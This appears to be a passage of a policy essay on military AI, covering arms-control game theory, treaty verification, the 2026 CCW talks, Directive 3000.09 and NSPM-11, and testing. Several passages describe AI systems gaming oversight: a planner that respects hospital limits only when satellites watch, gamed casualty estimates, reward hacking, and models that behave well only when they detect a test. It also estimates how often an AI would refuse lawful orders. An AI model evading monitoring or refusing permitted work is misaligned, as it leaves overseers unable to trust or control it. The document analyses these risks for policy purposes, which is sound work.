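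In the United States, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command on September 30, 2026. Project Agincourt has a year to build it. Vincent reports that a November 30 memorandum set deadlines of January 7, 2027 for nominating the first permanent commander and October 1, 2027 for an initial operating capability. Congress must authorize a new command of this type, but Owen West and Max Strasiser, who run the project, wrote that if no legislation arrives, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

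The plan is a clear case of anticipatory adoption, since the Pentagon is reorganizing around cheap drones without having lost a war to them. It is weaker evidence about outcome optimization, because a person can fly a cheap drone and the mission that West and Strasiser describe is to build uncrewed systems quickly and in large numbers. The mission also includes "winning the cost exchange." The ratio of a drone's cost to the value of what it destroys is easy to calculate, but a command that trained or bought software to improve it would be selecting on another tactical proxy.

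China is the clearest test of anticipatory adoption because it has not fought a major war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979, so its armed forces have to learn from exercises and from watching others. They are clearly interested in AI. Reuters reported in October 2025 that Chinese military purchasing notices increasingly mentioned DeepSeek's models, and that the state-owned arms maker Norinco had presented a vehicle that used DeepSeek to carry out support missions by itself. However, when Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reviewed dozens of articles in Chinese defense journals in 2024, he found that Chinese specialists worried that military AI was not yet trustworthy and that China lacked the data and testing to make it so.

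## Arms control between rival states

In the two-player game, both states drop their restraint, although both would be better off if they both kept it. A treaty could change that if a state would lose more than it gained by cheating.

### What a treaty would have to change

Suppose two rivals sign a treaty that keeps military convoys off hospital streets. Let p be the chance that a state notices when the other one cheats, and F the penalty the cheater then suffers. Cheating still gains dV and costs c in accidents and lost allies, but it now also carries an expected penalty of pF. Each state keeps the treaty if

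c + pF > dV

With the earlier numbers, c is 4 and dV is 10. If F is 20, the condition becomes 4 + 20p > 10, so p must exceed 0.3.

Nobody can fine a great power, so the main penalty for cheating is usually that the other side stops complying too. In the game, the cheater then loses 4 per round, so a penalty of 20 equals five rounds of losses. A government that expects a decisive war next year will not consider losses that far ahead. If it considers only one round, the penalty F is 4, and it will cheat even if its rival is certain to notice.

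Harsher penalties can't fully make up for poor detection. If the probability of detection, p, were 0.05, the penalty, F, would have to exceed 120, which is more than the whole contest is worth to either side. Few governments would believe a threat to do that much damage over a software setting.

False alarms weaken a treaty too. If a state that complies still faces a chance q of a false accusation, it expects to lose qF anyway, and the condition becomes

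c + (p − q)F > dV

With p = 0.4 and q = 0.15, the left side is only 9, so the treaty fails even though p is above 0.3.

### Why cheating with software is hard to detect

New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons until it expired in February 2026, let inspectors visit a base and count the warheads on a missile. Counting would not help verify limits on most military AI, because a drone carries the same camera and computer whether or not its software spares hospitals.

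States could instead compare the software. Each would register a cryptographic hash of its approved model, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Inspectors would then check randomly chosen drones against it. But a state could pass every inspection and load a different model the night before an attack. Because a software update can take minutes, a rival would have much less time to respond than it would to a banned missile, which takes years to build.

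A matching hash also doesn't show whether the approved model is restrained. Inspectors would have to test the model or read its training records. But a rival that can test a target-recognition system can learn what fools it, and an army might reasonably fear that more than cheating by the other side.

The United States and the Soviet Union had a similar problem in the 1970s, because satellite photographs could show a missile silo but not how many warheads the missile inside carried. Under a counting rule in their 1979 SALT II agreement, once either side had tested a type of missile with multiple warheads, every missile of that type counted as having them. A treaty could likewise count every aircraft of a type as autonomous once its owner had flown one autonomously. This might work for large aircraft, whose tests are hard to hide, but not for convoy-planning software on an ordinary server.

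A treaty that limits conduct can restrain an outcome-optimized system without requiring inspectors to examine the software or anyone to know how it works. For example, satellites could check a rule that military trucks stay 500 meters away from hospitals. If violations brought a real penalty, the army would have a reason to subtract it from the planner's delivery score, and training would then teach the planner to keep trucks away from hospitals. But the planner might also learn to send trucks past hospitals when no satellite was overhead, so the rule's effectiveness depends on the quality of the surveillance.

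### What an agreement could limit

| What the treaty limits | Can a rival observe it? | Would it reduce the pressure toward outcome-optimized AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Target classes, such as a ban on autonomous attacks on people | Partly, from wreckage and footage | Somewhat, by making some high-scoring actions costly |
| Human authorization of each attack | Poorly | A little, if officers really consider each case |
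| Numbers of weapons | Well for ships and aircraft, badly for small drones | Probably not |
| AI in nuclear command | Poorly | Only there, though mistakes there matter most |
| Training compute | Fairly well for large data centers | Unclear, because it limits capability rather than method |
| Training objective | Hardly at all | Yes, directly |

The limits that are easiest for a rival to check would mostly do the least to curb outcome optimization. A cap on numbers might even encourage it by giving each side a reason to get more out of every weapon. After the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 capped battleships, the navies competed to build the best cruisers it still allowed.

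Human authorization leaves a record, but the state that is supposed to comply keeps that record. A rival can't tell whether an officer studied a target for ten minutes or approved it in two seconds, because the state can produce the same log either way.

Training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, is easier to monitor because the largest data centers need specialized chips and enormous amounts of electricity. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. Inspectors could compare these snapshots with the developer's account of the training run. Such monitoring works better for pretraining than for reinforcement learning. Pretraining usually needs many chips working closely together, while in reinforcement learning separate machines can produce the attempts that a program then scores. In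 2025 the company Prime Intellect used reinforcement learning to train a 32-billion-parameter model on computers scattered around the world.

A cap on compute could also backfire by shifting states toward outcome-optimized AI. If reinforcement learning gives more capability per dollar, as Karpathy thought in 2025, a state with a fixed amount of compute might use more of it for that kind of training. The cap would still slow development of the most capable systems, outcome-optimized or not, which may be reason enough to want one.

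### Where earlier limits held and where they failed

Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth compared past attempts at arms control in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022). They found that countries are more likely to give up a weapon if it seems horrible relative to its military value. Countries are also more likely to do so if the line between allowed and forbidden is clear, if few countries have to agree, and if they can tell whether the others comply. They thought a ban on all military AI was infeasible but that narrower limits might work.

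Blinding lasers met most of these conditions. In 1995 states agreed to ban laser weapons designed to blind people permanently. No army depended on such weapons, and armies could still use lasers to measure distances and guide bombs. The ban has largely held without inspections, which suggests that p matters little when dV is small.

The record on chemical weapons is more mixed. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of poison gas in war but not its possession. Germany and Britain both had large stocks in the Second World War, and neither used them on the battlefield against the other, partly because each expected retaliation. But Italy used gas in Ethiopia and Japan used it in China, against opponents who could not retaliate in kind. If those opponents had been able to impose a penalty, the protocol might have protected them too.

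The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 banned possession too and set up an inspectorate. By 2023 its members had destroyed all their declared stockpiles. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up the weapons it declared, but then used chemical weapons again, so even good inspectors can miss what a government hides.

The rules for submarines failed completely. Agreements of 1930 and 1936 required a submarine to bring a merchant ship's crew and passengers to safety before sinking it. The submarine had to surface to do this, which exposed it to the ship's guns and gave the crew time to radio for help. Germany accepted the rules in 1936 and abandoned them in stages after war broke out in 1939. The United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

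The submarine rules failed because they took away the submarine's main advantage, and no available penalty outweighed the value of surprise. Violations were easy to detect, since everyone could see which ships had sunk. A rule requiring an officer to approve every shot by a missile defense system would have the same problem, because the officer would be too slow. A promise to keep AI from launching nuclear weapons is more like the ban on blinding lasers, since few generals want an AI that can do that anyway.

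### The review conference of November 2026

The ban on blinding lasers is a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The main talks on autonomous weapons have taken place under the same convention since 2014. In 2023 the members asked an expert group to draft elements of an instrument but did not decide whether it would be binding. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that 42 countries called the group's draft a sufficient basis for negotiations in September 2025, and that more than 70 supported it a year later.

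The convention's members met in Geneva from November 16, 2026, to decide what to do next. Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which summarizes reporting by the Guardian, reports that a coalition of 50 states, including France, Germany and Brazil, wanted the expert group to negotiate for 25 days in 2027 and deliver a draft protocol that year. Midway through the conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots announced that 98 states supported a binding agreement, but JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) describes the same 98 as supporting one or being open to it.

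The convention decides by consensus among 128 members, so any one member can block a treaty. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026), whose organization Lex International campaigns for a treaty, describes how the text was cut back on the last night. At around 2 a.m. it still included a proposal to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By 3:30, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the mention of prohibitions was gone. Delegates said the Russian team claimed to have no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind.

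Under the final compromise, the expert group will draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will then decide whether it will be binding. The Swiss chair called this a significant achievement for humanitarian disarmament, according to Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted that states had not agreed on a clear mandate to negotiate. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted treaty negotiations to begin by 2026, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

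### What the main governments want

The United States prefers voluntary norms and largely wants each state to set its own controls in line with existing international law. It has argued since at least 2018 that autonomy can spare civilians by making weapons more precise, and that a broad ban would prevent this. Precision helps civilians only if the operator wants to avoid harming them, but the argument is still a real objection to banning autonomy as such.

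Russia also holds that existing law is sufficient. JURIST reports that Russia cited its own 2024 paper arguing that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns with states' defense interests. Besides objecting to the content of the rules, Russia held up the agenda on the first day in Geneva.

China's position is less clear. In a 2018 working paper, it defined unacceptable weapons narrowly, as those that are lethal, operate without human control throughout a mission, kill indiscriminately, cannot be switched off, and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. Few armies would want such a weapon, so a ban would barely constrain China. The last criterion is unusual because it concerns how a system learns. Reuters names the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents of binding rules in 2026, but not China. *China urges stronger arms control cooperation* (China Daily, 2026) reports that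 a Chinese official called at the UN in October for stronger multilateral arms control in general.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a treaty on autonomous weapons. Supporters argue that the laws of war weren't written for machines that choose targets, and that a ban is easier to reach before the weapons become common. The ICRC has recommended since 2021 that states ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users can't adequately predict. A ban on unpredictable weapons would come closest to addressing outcome optimization, since training on results can produce methods that nobody expected. But rivals could easily disagree about which systems are predictable.

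The firmest opponents of the rules proposed in Geneva are major military powers or states at war, which fits the claim that rivalry makes states unwilling to give up military options. This is weak evidence, because a country that can't build advanced autonomous weapons gives up little by supporting a ban. The proposed rules would not restrict many of the systems at issue. The convoy planner is not a weapon, and a targeting program trained on mission results would satisfy a rule requiring human control if an officer approved its suggestions.

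Supporters could go outside the convention and write a treaty among themselves, as states did for antipersonnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Løvold favors looking outside the convention. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026) cites the Guardian's observation that the convention has produced no new law regulating weapons in 30 years. But a treaty without the United States, Russia and China would not restrain the rivals that matter most here, and the 2025 votes to leave the mine treaty suggest that members may leave once they feel threatened.

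### Votes, summits and the promise on nuclear weapons

Majorities are easier to win in the UN General Assembly, whose resolutions don't bind states. In December 2023 it adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons by 152 votes to 4. The United States voted for it and Russia voted against. In November 2025 the Assembly's disarmament committee approved another by 156 votes to 5, and the United States joined Russia in voting against it.

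Support from the great powers has also faded at the summits on responsible military AI. The United States and China both endorsed the statement of the first summit, in The Hague in 2023. In Seoul in 2024, the United States endorsed the result but China did not. In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the declaration, and neither the United States nor China did. The Dutch defense minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said there that governments faced a prisoner's dilemma, because they wanted responsible limits but feared falling behind their adversaries.

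The clearest agreement between the two strongest rivals, the United States and China, came in November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain, France and the United States had made a similar commitment in 2022. The one-sentence statement with China includes no inspections or penalties, and it probably doesn't need them, because a leader who handed that decision to a program would give up personal power and risk an accidental war.

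The agreement still allows AI in early warning and in advising leaders. In Petrov's case, people controlled the decision throughout, but the false information came from a machine. A more useful agreement would also cover how such systems report uncertainty, but compliance would be much harder to verify.

American and Chinese officials held a first round of government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. When Presidents Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025, the results they announced were about tariffs, rare earths and soybeans.

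### Whether self-interest could produce a moratorium

Some researchers think that fear of AI itself could restrain rival states in a way that weapons treaties have not. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that two selfish states might both stop racing toward superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly everything. Two of the seven coauthors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on developing superintelligence.

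In the model, each of two states either races or pauses. A state gets 1 if it wins safely, and 0 if its rival wins safely and takes everything. Both states lose C in a catastrophe. A racing state that wins has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and a pausing state that wins has none. In the version with the least technological uncertainty, racing against a rival that pauses multiplies a state's odds of winning by about 4.5.

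Take two equally capable states. If both pause, each has an even chance of winning safely, which is worth 0.5. If one races while the other pauses, its chance of winning rises to about 82 percent, and its expected payoff is

0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C)

This is less than 0.5 if C is above about 1.6, so a state that thinks a catastrophe would be at least that bad will pause as long as its rival does. If the rival is racing, pausing is the better choice only when C is above about 8.9. Between these values, it is stable for both states to pause and also for both to race, and the outcome depends on what each state expects the other to do.

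The outcome changes when one state has a lead. Suppose C is 2 and the leader would win 88 percent of the time if both states chose the same policy. The leader does best to pause even if the other state races, which would cut the leader's chance of winning to 62 percent. The other state does best to race, because it has little chance of winning otherwise. Roussel and colleagues call this situation subversion, and it counts against the expectation that the leading country's caution will spread.

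The model improves on the usual claim that racing is always rational, since it allows for a catastrophe worse than defeat. But its "pause" is odd, because a state that pauses can still develop superintelligence and win, with perfect safety. The assumed 15 percent risk also matters. If a government thinks the risk is 5 percent, C has to reach about 2.9 instead of 1.6 before two equal states can both pause, because in the model a smaller risk reduces the danger of racing by more than it reduces the speed gained.

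Between the two thresholds, each government also has to know whether the other has really paused, which again depends on detection. One critic quoted in the paper, a writer at the American Enterprise Institute, warned that a pause by the United States alone would give China an enormous advantage, and pointed out that Alibaba's chief executive had announced a path to superintelligence backed by over $53 billion.

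Roussel and colleagues think governments are taking the danger more seriously, and cite President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety and that year's summit at Bletchley Park. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so the trend is less steady than they suggest. Even a moratorium on superintelligence would not cover less capable military AI, so armies could keep training planning and targeting systems on measured results.

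### Deterring rivals by threatening sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a form of restraint that relies on threats instead of trust. They argue that a state will sabotage a rival's AI project rather than let the rival gain permanent dominance or lose control of an AI that endangers everyone. It would use cyberattacks to spoil training runs or, if necessary, attack data centers. They think fear of sabotage could deter both sides from an all-out race, and that something like this deterrence already exists. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

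In the treaty condition, the threat provides F without a court or agreement. It also requires much less proof than a treaty, because a worried government can act on its own intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues also want to make the arrangement safer by setting clear escalation steps, being more open about data centers, and locating them far from cities.

The comparison with nuclear weapons is weak because nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an unmistakable attack, while sabotage has to come before the rival succeeds. Nobody can be sure how close the rival is, so a government might strike too early out of fear or too late out of caution. A missile strike on a nuclear power's data center could also start the war that the threat was supposed to prevent.

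Sabotage may not stop the project either. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and Iraq responded by expanding a secret nuclear program. The Stuxnet computer worm destroyed about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but Iran later installed many more. An AI developer whose training run failed could restart from a saved copy, perhaps in a better-protected building.

The threat of sabotage would also get in the way of arms control. Inspectors would need a list of data centers, but saboteurs could use the same list to pick targets, so each side would have a reason to hide what a treaty needs it to show. The proposal also does nothing about outcome optimization that falls short of a bid for dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that states adopt AI-enabled weapons to stay competitive and integrate AI carefully into command and control.

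## Doctrine, testing and purchasing rules within one state

A state can also restrain its own forces without a treaty or any inspection of a rival's software. It can write doctrine, refuse to field a weapon that fails a test, and decide what it will pay for. But the same government can undo these rules whenever it thinks a rival is pulling ahead.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

American rules on autonomous weapons come mainly from the Department of Defense's *Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. Its central requirement is that weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force.

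The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and attack targets by itself after someone activates it. It lets officials approve such weapons and does not require a person to approve every strike. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected, such as one tank or a particular formation of tanks. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out before the 2023 revision that Pentagon policy had never used the phrase "human in the loop", and the new text doesn't use it either. Yet in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Pentagon official says that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop".

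Suppose an officer sends a drone to destroy any air-defense radar it finds in a certain valley over the next hour. The officer has judged the place, the time and the kind of target, but never sees the radar that the drone hits. The Pentagon could consider that enough judgment. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, the required level of judgment has no formal definition, and American diplomats said in 2016 that this was deliberate because the right level depends on the situation. The article also describes a harder case, in which a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation and the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not settle whether the swarm may then hunt for the tanks one by one.

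The review process is more demanding than the judgment standard. Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding. Among other things, they check that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that lawyers have reviewed the weapon, much as Article 36 requires. A substantial change to the algorithms, the mission or the targets requires a new review. The weapon must also pass realistic tests against enemies who adapt. If it cannot finish an attack within the time and area the commander intended, it must stop or request an operator's input.

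The main exemption from senior review covers supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles by shooting at incoming missiles and other equipment. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review when there is an urgent military need. Breaking Defense reported that the 2023 revision lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24 without adding major new limits on development. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revision an inadequate response to the risks.

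Most of these rules are meant to ensure reliability and obedience. The directive is meant to prevent "unintended engagements", which it defines as force against people or objects that commanders did not intend to target, including civilian harm beyond what the law and the commander's intent allow. A weapon that did exactly what a ruthless commander wanted would fail only if it broke the law.

The directive also leaves out cyber operations, unarmed vehicles, mines, and any software that is not itself a weapon. It doesn't cover the convoy planner, and it probably doesn't cover a separate program that only recommends targets to an officer. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat the software that links sensors, decisions and weapons as a weapon system in its own right. Leaving out cyber operations matters because they are one of the fields where rivalry can select most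 strongly for outcome-optimized AI.

### The order to revise it

On June 5, 2026, President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and told it to review the text annually after that. In *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), the White House criticizes earlier administrations for slowing the adoption of AI while competitors deployed autonomous technology "with little regard for appropriate human oversight or civil liberties". The government is citing its rivals' lack of restraint as it reconsiders one of its own restraints, as the fourth premise predicts.

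But Trump asked for more testing in some respects, and he did not tell the Pentagon which safeguards to drop. The memorandum calls for standard testing methods, a test range for AI, and systems that are reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines steerability as the ability to shape a system's internal behavior to pursue "a given set of objectives", so a system can be steerable without being restrained. It also requires the government to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable an AI system the armed forces depend on.

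NSPM-11 may also have ended a White House ban on using AI to remove a human "in the loop" from actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) quotes the ban, which came from guidance under President Biden's National Security Memorandum 25. NSPM-11 rescinds both that memorandum and its associated guidance. The classified annex that Trump ordered could restore the ban, and the nuclear policy that Congress adopted in December 2024 is still in effect.

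Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, objected largely on military grounds. In a letter to Hegseth, Gallego (2026) warned that a hasty revision could lead to friendly fire and the deaths of civilians in countries that host American forces. Those countries might then close their bases or airspace to the United States. An enemy could exploit this by tricking a poorly tested weapon into causing such an incident. Gallego asked for answers by June 26, but had received none when he spoke to NOTUS about a week after writing. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 revision, was less worried because he trusted the military to insist on reliable weapons.

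The 90 days ended on September 3. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a revised directive by early December, though it could have issued one without releasing it.

The Pentagon had already changed its targeting doctrine that way. According to SoftwareSeni's *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?*, it approved the new text in April without announcing it, and Bloomberg reported on it on June 25. Sputnik's *媒体：五角大楼允许AI在未来军事目标选择中发挥更大作用* (2026) summarizes Western reporting on the change. According to that summary, people still initiate actions under current rules, but the doctrine allows for a possible move to AI initiating them under human control, and the speed of future wars and opponents' progress in AI might even require full autonomy. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet and has reasons to make American policy look reckless, but its version is milder than SoftwareSeni's, in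 which officers already only monitor strikes that AI initiates. Without the text, outsiders can't tell how far the change goes. If Sputnik's summary is accurate, the doctrine keeps people in place for now but treats rivalry as a reason to remove them later.

*Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) describes a November memo meant to shorten the approval process for buying and fielding weapons that destroy drones. Vincent also reports that the leaders of the planned Autonomous Warfare Command intended to discuss special purchasing powers with Congress by the end of December.

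### The Senate's provisions

Congress was moving the other way on some points. On June 10, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defense bill that would write the directive's review process into law, so that a secretary could no longer abolish it alone. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the bill would also require that operators be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control, and that the system keep records of how it selected targets. The Pentagon would have to collect reports of failures and near misses. The bill would prohibit AI from deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but not from helping to choose nuclear targets.

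The text largely follows a Democratic bill, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it, which is some evidence that rivalry does not make every politician drop restraint. But the committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies, and it chose an office whose budget the Pentagon wanted to cut by two-thirds to check the tests.

The bill apparently had not become law by early December. The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA Resources* covers a separate House version, and the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, which summarizes a November spending draft, still cites the Senate bill by its number. The bill will lapse if the two chambers do not agree before the new Congress meets in January.

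### British and Chinese policy

Britain uses similarly flexible language. The standard in the Ministry of Defence's Joint Service Publication 936 of November 2024 is "appropriate human oversight", as quoted by The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site. A related British policy refers to "meaningful human control" through human involvement that suits the context. Neither phrase specifies how long an officer must study a target before approving a strike. The British rules are broader in scope, however, and apply to AI throughout defense, not only to weapons, so they would cover a convoy planner.

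China's 2021 position paper on military AI says that weapon systems should always stay under human control and that people should be able to stop them at any time. As written, this is stricter than the American directive, but China does not appear to have published a review procedure for applying it. Outsiders cannot check whether any official has ever rejected a weapon because of this principle.

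### Scoring harm as well as success

The directive tells officials what to check after a developer has designed a system. A state can also change what the system learns to pursue. Suppose an army trains a strike planner only on the number of targets it hits. Plan A is expected to hit 10 targets and kill 3 civilians, and plan B to hit 8 targets and kill nobody, so the planner prefers A. If the army subtracts k points for each expected death, the scores become

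A = 10 − 3k

B = 8

Plan B wins when 3k is greater than 2, so any penalty above two-thirds of a point per death reverses the choice.

The table adds two more plans to show how a hard limit differs from a penalty. The penalty subtracts one point per death, while the limit bars any plan expected to kill more than two civilians.

| Plan | Hits | Expected deaths | Score on hits alone | Score with a penalty of 1 per death | Score with a limit of 2 deaths |
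|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 3 | 10 | 7 | Barred |
| B | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| C | 9 | 2 | 9 | 7 | 9 |
| D | 15 | 5 | 15 | 10 | Barred |

With the penalty alone, plan D wins, because enough hits can outweigh any number of deaths. The limit alone rules out D however many targets it would hit, but deaths below the limit do not count against a plan, so C beats B. A limit on each plan also does not cap total deaths, since a hundred plans like C would kill 200 people. Using the penalty and the limit together selects B.

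This gives the army two fewer hits than plan A offers. The estimate of deaths also becomes the next thing to game. With a penalty of one point per death, plan A beats B again if its estimate falls from 3 deaths to just under 2. A harsher penalty gives an honest estimate more weight, but it also increases the reward for understating deaths. At 10 points per death, each death left out of the estimate raises a plan's score by 10 points instead of 1.

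Estimates of civilian deaths can be too low without anyone lying. If the estimate counts only people whom a drone has recently seen, the planner may learn to target buildings that no drone has watched. Choosing the best of thousands of plans also favors those whose estimates happen to be too low. Early in the 2026 war with Iran, American forces struck a girls' school that outdated data reportedly listed as a military facility, according to NOTUS. A planner using that data might have predicted no civilian deaths.

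An army can make casualty estimates harder to game by having a separate team build the estimator, assuming that unobserved buildings are occupied, and comparing the estimates with investigations after strikes. These investigations take people and money, and an army has an interest in finding few deaths when it investigates itself. Gallego asked Hegseth whether the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group had any staff dedicated to reducing civilian harm. A company that wins contracts on hits alone has little reason to pay for a good casualty estimator.

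Escalation is harder to score than deaths because there are few past cases for estimating how likely an act is to widen a war. An army could instead subtract points for particular acts, such as crossing a border or striking a nuclear power's early-warning radar, but the planner could still escalate through acts that nobody thought to list.

### Testing against deception and unfamiliar conditions

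In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), Paul Scharre describes a DARPA project in which engineers spent six days training a robot's detection system on Marines who walked around it. Eight Marines then tried to reach the robot undetected, and all of them succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 meters, two hid under a cardboard box, and one walked up disguised as a fir tree. The system had learned to detect people walking, and its training had included no examples of people somersaulting.

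The directive's requirement to test against adaptive enemies addresses this problem. A tester can pay a separate team for every trick that works, and keep some of the test terrain, weather and decoys hidden from the developers. These tests also help catch reward hacking.

Good testing takes a long time. If a weapon attacks the wrong thing in one of every 1,000 missions, testers need about 3,000 missions to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it happen at least once, because 0.999^3,000 is about 0.05. That would take 300 days at ten live flights a day. The January 2026 memorandum called for the newest models to be in use within 30 days of release. Simulated missions are much faster, but they include only the tricks somebody thought of.

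Enemies will keep inventing new tricks after the tests end. More capable models may also recognize when they are being tested. In 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes wrote that it suspected it was being tested. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test could pass every review and still cause harm in a war.

### Refusing clearly unlawful orders

Soldiers have a duty to refuse clearly unlawful orders, and the Pentagon's law of war manual gives firing on shipwrecked people as an example. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues argue in *Law-Following AI* (2025) that developers should build AI agents to obey a core set of laws even when users tell them not to. Otherwise governments could get "AI henchmen", loyal agents that break the law on request. The danger is greatest inside government, because an official who wants to abuse power usually needs help from many people, some of whom may refuse.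 AI agents that never refuse would remove that check.

A developer can train the convoy planner to refuse illegal orders, or add a second program that checks each plan and blocks the illegal ones. Either would stop an officer who ordered the planner to hide ammunition in ambulances.

The main drawback is that the system will sometimes refuse lawful orders. Suppose a planner receives 10,000 orders, of which 10 are clearly unlawful, and it judges 99 percent of both kinds correctly. It will refuse about 10 unlawful orders and about 100 lawful ones. About one refusal in eleven would be right, and officers would soon get used to overriding them. Judge Katsas's worry about AI models shutting down during operations applies here. An army can limit the problem by restricting refusals to a short list of flagrant crimes and sending doubtful cases to a lawyer. The rule against excessive civilian harm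 is poorly suited to automatic refusal because reasonable lawyers disagree about how to apply it.

Refusal also depends on what the system knows, so an officer could avoid it by describing the ambulances as ordinary trucks, or by having one system load the crates and another choose the vehicles. A state that wanted to commit the crime could retrain the model, although that would take time and leave witnesses. Refusal is therefore more useful against a rogue officer than against a lawless government.

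Such a system is compatible with much of what the Pentagon demanded from Anthropic, as long as the government decides which orders it refuses. NSPM-11 requires military AI to operate in accordance with the law and to respect the lawful chain of command. A buyer could write both requirements into a contract by requiring the system to follow every lawful order and refuse any clearly criminal one.

### Reserving decisions for people with time to decide

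A state can also list decisions that no program may make, such as using nuclear weapons, attacking a new country, killing a foreign leader, or launching any strike expected to kill many civilians. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American planners needed the defense secretary's approval for strikes they expected to kill more than about 30 civilians.

Watson (2026), in *Algorithmic Speed and the Future of Lethality*, points out that layers of review, limited attention and delay have always restricted how quickly armies turn destructive power into actual force. Software that removes the delay also removes that limit, unless someone deliberately replaces it.

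Reserving decisions for people is less of a burden than it may seem. NOTUS reported that Claude helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the Iran war. A single officer reviewing them all would have had 86 seconds for each. Spending half an hour on each attack would take 500 hours, or about 63 officers on eight-hour shifts. A large military could assign 63 officers, though finding that many with the right training would be harder, and some targets would move while the officers deliberated.

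AI can free up planning time. American forces have long planned each day's air missions on a 72-hour cycle, and CSET's *Beyond Targeting* suggests that software could shorten that cycle while keeping human judgment. If the paperwork took one day instead of three, commanders could spend some of the time saved examining the hardest targets. They could instead run three planning cycles in the time of one, and pressure from a rival makes that the more likely choice.

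An officer can be present without deciding anything, which weakens this approach. People tend to accept suggestions from a machine that is usually right, and a reviewer who rejects a target slows everybody else down. An army could test its officers by adding false targets to the queue and measuring how many they catch. The rule is also easy to withdraw if the army's drones can already attack without approval. Just Security reports that Anduril's Altius drones can apparently carry out a whole attack by themselves, but that in 2023 an operator still had to approve each attack.

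### Whether unilateral rules handicap the state that keeps them

Ross Coffman, a retired American general, told Schogol of Task & Purpose that China, Russia, North Korea and Iran want AI to replace people in war. His example was a weapon that fires automatically when it detects movement. Russia may already have a more sophisticated weapon, the V2U drone, which Ukrainian intelligence reported in 2025 could choose and attack targets without an operator. If rivals use such weapons, an American officer who stops to review each target could lose to a machine that attacks without waiting for human review.

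With the numbers in the earlier two-player game, that objection is correct. But fear of losing allies could reverse the result, just as fear of accidents could in that game. If host countries would close their bases after a massacre, as Gallego fears, a state might do better to keep the rule whatever its rival does. *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy* (Aftergood, 2016) quotes a Pentagon targeting manual that makes a similar point, warning of "negative strategic repercussions" from carelessness in extreme cases.

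Many of the rules in Directive 3000.09 would make sense even for an army with no concern for foreigners. A weapon that fires at anything that moves will fire at its owner's troops, and an enemy could use decoys to exhaust its ammunition. Testing, an off switch and protection against hacking help the army that requires them. They slow the army down at first, but recalling a weapon after it has shot friendly troops also causes delay.

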